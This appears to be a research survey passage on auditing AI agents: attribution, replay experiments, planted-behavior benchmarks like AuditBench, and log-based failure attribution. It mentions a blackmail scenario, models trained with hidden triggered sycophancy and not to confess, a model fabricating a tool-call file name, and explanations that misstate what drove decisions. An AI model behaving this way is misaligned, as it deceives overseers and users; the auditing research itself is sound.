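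Randomness is a more basic obstacle, because the classical method assumes that the same input always gives the same result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points out this assumption and introduces versions for unreliable tests. If the responsible differences produce misbehavior in 30% of runs, a single test will miss it 70% of the time, and the search may discard the cause. Nine runs would catch it at least once 96% of the time. But if the agent also misbehaves in 5% of runs without the cause, it will misbehave at least once in nine of those runs 37% of the time. Each step therefore has to compare rates, and telling 5% from 30% takes about 33 runs per condition. Errors also accumulate over the search. If each of 20 independent tests has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%.

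Cutting a story in half may also leave text that makes no sense. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which applies delta debugging to the examples in a prompt, mentions a hierarchical version that follows the structure of the input. In the blackmail scenario, that could mean removing whole emails before individual sentences.

### Scoring the parts of a prompt

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, study a related problem: which parts of a model's context led it to generate a particular statement? Their method removes random sets of sentences, calculates how probable the original statement is each time, and fits a formula:

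log-odds of the statement ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and each w is that sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, so it needs fewer removals.

The design resembles the shopping experiment, with sentences as the features. Using probabilities instead of sampled actions avoids much of the noise, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. The scores also apply to one exact statement, but an agent can word the same threat in many ways. And a sum of separate scores cannot represent two sentences that matter only together. Later methods extend the approach to long contexts (TracLLM, 2025) and to agents' actions (*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, 2026).

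### Having a model write the variants

A language model can also propose features that are not on any list. Petri, the auditing program described earlier, expands short seed instructions into conversations, and a related tool, Bloom, generates tests of a behavior from seeds. Both explore many situations, but finding a cause also requires matched comparisons.

Karvonen and colleagues' program, CHIVE, automates those comparisons. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model picks out an unexpected behavior. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and measuring how the behavior's rate changes. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

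In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, the error occurred in only one of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not, so the model apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. In another case, a model made up a file name for a tool call because a rule prohibited any other text. Without the rule, it reported that the file was missing.

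The researchers trust the measured changes but not the investigator's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They also removed from their evaluation data any edits that changed several things at once and any behaviors that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna.

Searching from large blocks to small ones has already worked in CoinRun, where Li and colleagues used it to find the steps that lost reward. A game's code lists everything that can differ between two levels. A complete list of a story's sentences can miss the feature that matters, because that feature may be an impression that several sentences create together.

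### Editing what an agent remembers

An experimenter can also edit an agent's record of its own episode. The cleanest edit keeps the words and changes only their apparent author. In one experiment reviewed in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), models corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from outside than when it appeared among their own thoughts.

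Other edits repair an error in the record, insert one, or replace part of the record with neutral text of the same length. The neutral text is a control for the effect of editing the record at all.

However, a repaired record may not match the environment. If an agent has deleted a file and the experimenter erases the deletion from its record, the file will still be missing, and the agent will have no reason to expect that. To learn the full effect of the deletion, the experimenter has to restart from a point before it happened.

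### Replaying from a saved step

On a live service, going back is usually impossible. Nobody can unsend an email, and other customers keep changing what is in stock. Canale and Soulis therefore built a simulated online retailer whose state a program can restore. The program repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each result matches the original exactly. It then replaces one action and lets the same agent finish the task five times. The score is:

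causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

The second rate comes from five fresh attempts that start at the same step. It matters because agents often recover by themselves. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Comparing a correction only with the original failure would attribute those recoveries to the correction.

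In one run, an agent handled a customer's claim for a late delivery but sent an inadequate email. Several models each suggested one replacement action:

| Replacement | Successes with it | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Refund a different amount at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Send a better email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

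The better email probably repaired the run. Looking up the order may have too, although a difference of three successes in five attempts could be chance. If both work, the run has no single decisive step.

Some replay studies use weaker comparisons. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one search result, replays the search from that step, and attributes all later differences in the agent's behavior to the missing document. This attribution is valid only if nothing random also changed. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that one pair of random continuations does not establish what an action contributed.

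A saved state can also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed script. Restored copies of a state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the program's position in its stream of random numbers. Once they saved that too, all 24 matched the original run. The final result of the task was the same in every case, so checking only the result would have missed the problem.

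Even with perfect replay, two episodes soon stop being comparable step by step once one of them is edited. An edit at step 3 of a 66-step run can lead the agent to different documents and then to different actions, so that step 40 of one run has no counterpart in the other. The experimenter can measure the edit's total effect on the outcome, but has to branch the run again at later steps to find out how the effect spread.

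Saving states and branching from them carries over well from games and robots to agents in a sandbox, a closed copy of their working environment. *RESCUE* (2026) branches robot policies 4 to 16 times from each saved state, after checking that restoring the state without disturbing it reproduces the original run. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) branches the same way in a physics simulator. When the model runs on a provider's servers, though, experimenters usually have to average over many continuations from each saved state.

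### Planted behaviors as an answer key

Researchers can test whether investigators identify the right cause by training a behavior into a model and asking the investigators to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, one for each combination of 14 behaviors, two methods of planting them and two methods of training models not to confess. Some of the behaviors have a specific trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

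The investigator was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the investigation counted as successful if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Having the target continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

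Petri's summaries lowered the overall success rate partly because they steered investigators toward hypotheses such as self-preservation. Its standard seeds mostly involve high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviors resemble. Investigators who only chatted with the model rarely discovered its special treatment of Anthropic researchers. But when a tool had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, investigators succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

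The success rate also depended on which training methods instilled the behavior. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest combination and 22.2% for the hardest. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better on both.

Benchmark models need to be checked to confirm that they show their documented behaviors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior in more than half of its responses to trigger prompts, and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed. If an investigator finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

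Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In earlier tests with planted behaviors, tools that read a network's internal activity helped investigators. But when Karvonen and colleagues gave three such tools to models predicting which prompt edits would change a naturally occurring behavior, none improved the predictions. The tools often detected both the feature and the behavior but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

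The T-maze had a more reliable answer key because the researchers built the link between floor and reward into every training maze, and the trained agent could do little except walk. A language model also has habits from its earlier training, so an investigator may find a real problem that nobody planted and get no credit for it.

### Asking the model for its reasons

Language agents can explain their decisions, which game and robot agents generally can't. Tafveez tested whether these explanations identify what drives a decision. When the models chose to inspect the safety evidence, 92% to 100% of their explanations cited a comparison of expected gains and losses, in which probability matters as much as severity. Yet raising the stated probability of a problem from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 points, while raising the severity from negligible to high increased it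 by 74 points for o3.

Tafveez then took cases in which a model had declined to inspect and changed one feature at a time. Removing the cost of inspecting reversed 91% to 100% of the decisions, depending on the model. Raising the probability to 70% reversed 9% for o3, 19% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66% for Claude Opus 4.8. Changing how the scenario presented the evidence could reverse close decisions, but the models seldom mentioned the presentation. These percentages are not average effects, because the cases were chosen on the grounds that the edit might matter. The results still show that a model can cite a feature that had little influence on its decision and leave out one that determined it.

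### Having another model read the log

Reading a log takes far less compute than replaying an episode. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents in which each run has one step labeled as the decisive mistake. The first methods found that step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the collection and 8.8% in the other. *FALAT* (2026) raised these figures to 46.0% and 29.1%. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) averaged 44.0% on the shorter logs and 26.9% on the longer ones across five models, and stronger models were not clearly better.

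The labels are uncertain. For *ReCast* (2026), three models read 1,496 failed runs and agreed unanimously on the responsible step in only about half. Even when models agree, they can be wrong, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that combining several automated readers does not by itself make attribution reliable.

High scores can also come from the way people assign labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming the last step matched 67% to 96% of the labels in their tests. They could confirm by replay a decisive step, meaning an action after which the agent could no longer reach the goal, in only 66 of their 596 failures (11.1%). On those 66, blaming the last step did little better than chance. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early.

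Replay tests a different skill from agreement with labels. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to read failed runs and propose one replacement action for each. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, although none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-6 Astra picked the step favored by the other models most often, in 87% of runs, but ranked eighth at repairing them. Answers about single runs also varied, with GPT-6 Luna choosing the same step only 74% of the time when asked twice.

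Log readers are more accurate about totals than about individual runs. In Who&When, they correctly identified which agent made the most decisive mistakes overall, even though they were often wrong about single runs. But a total can reflect the test's design. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of attacks on agents in which responses from online services carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks. Such responses accounted for 84.9% of the successful attacks, nearly the same share, so the total doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to them.

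A test of log readers is more reliable when researchers know the cause of a failure because they introduced it, as in the altered CoinRun games. Who&When Pro, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe, contains 12,326 labels from runs that its creators replayed up to a chosen step before injecting one error. An injected error may be easier to spot than one the agent makes itself, so a reader's score on these runs may overstate how well it would do on ordinary failures.
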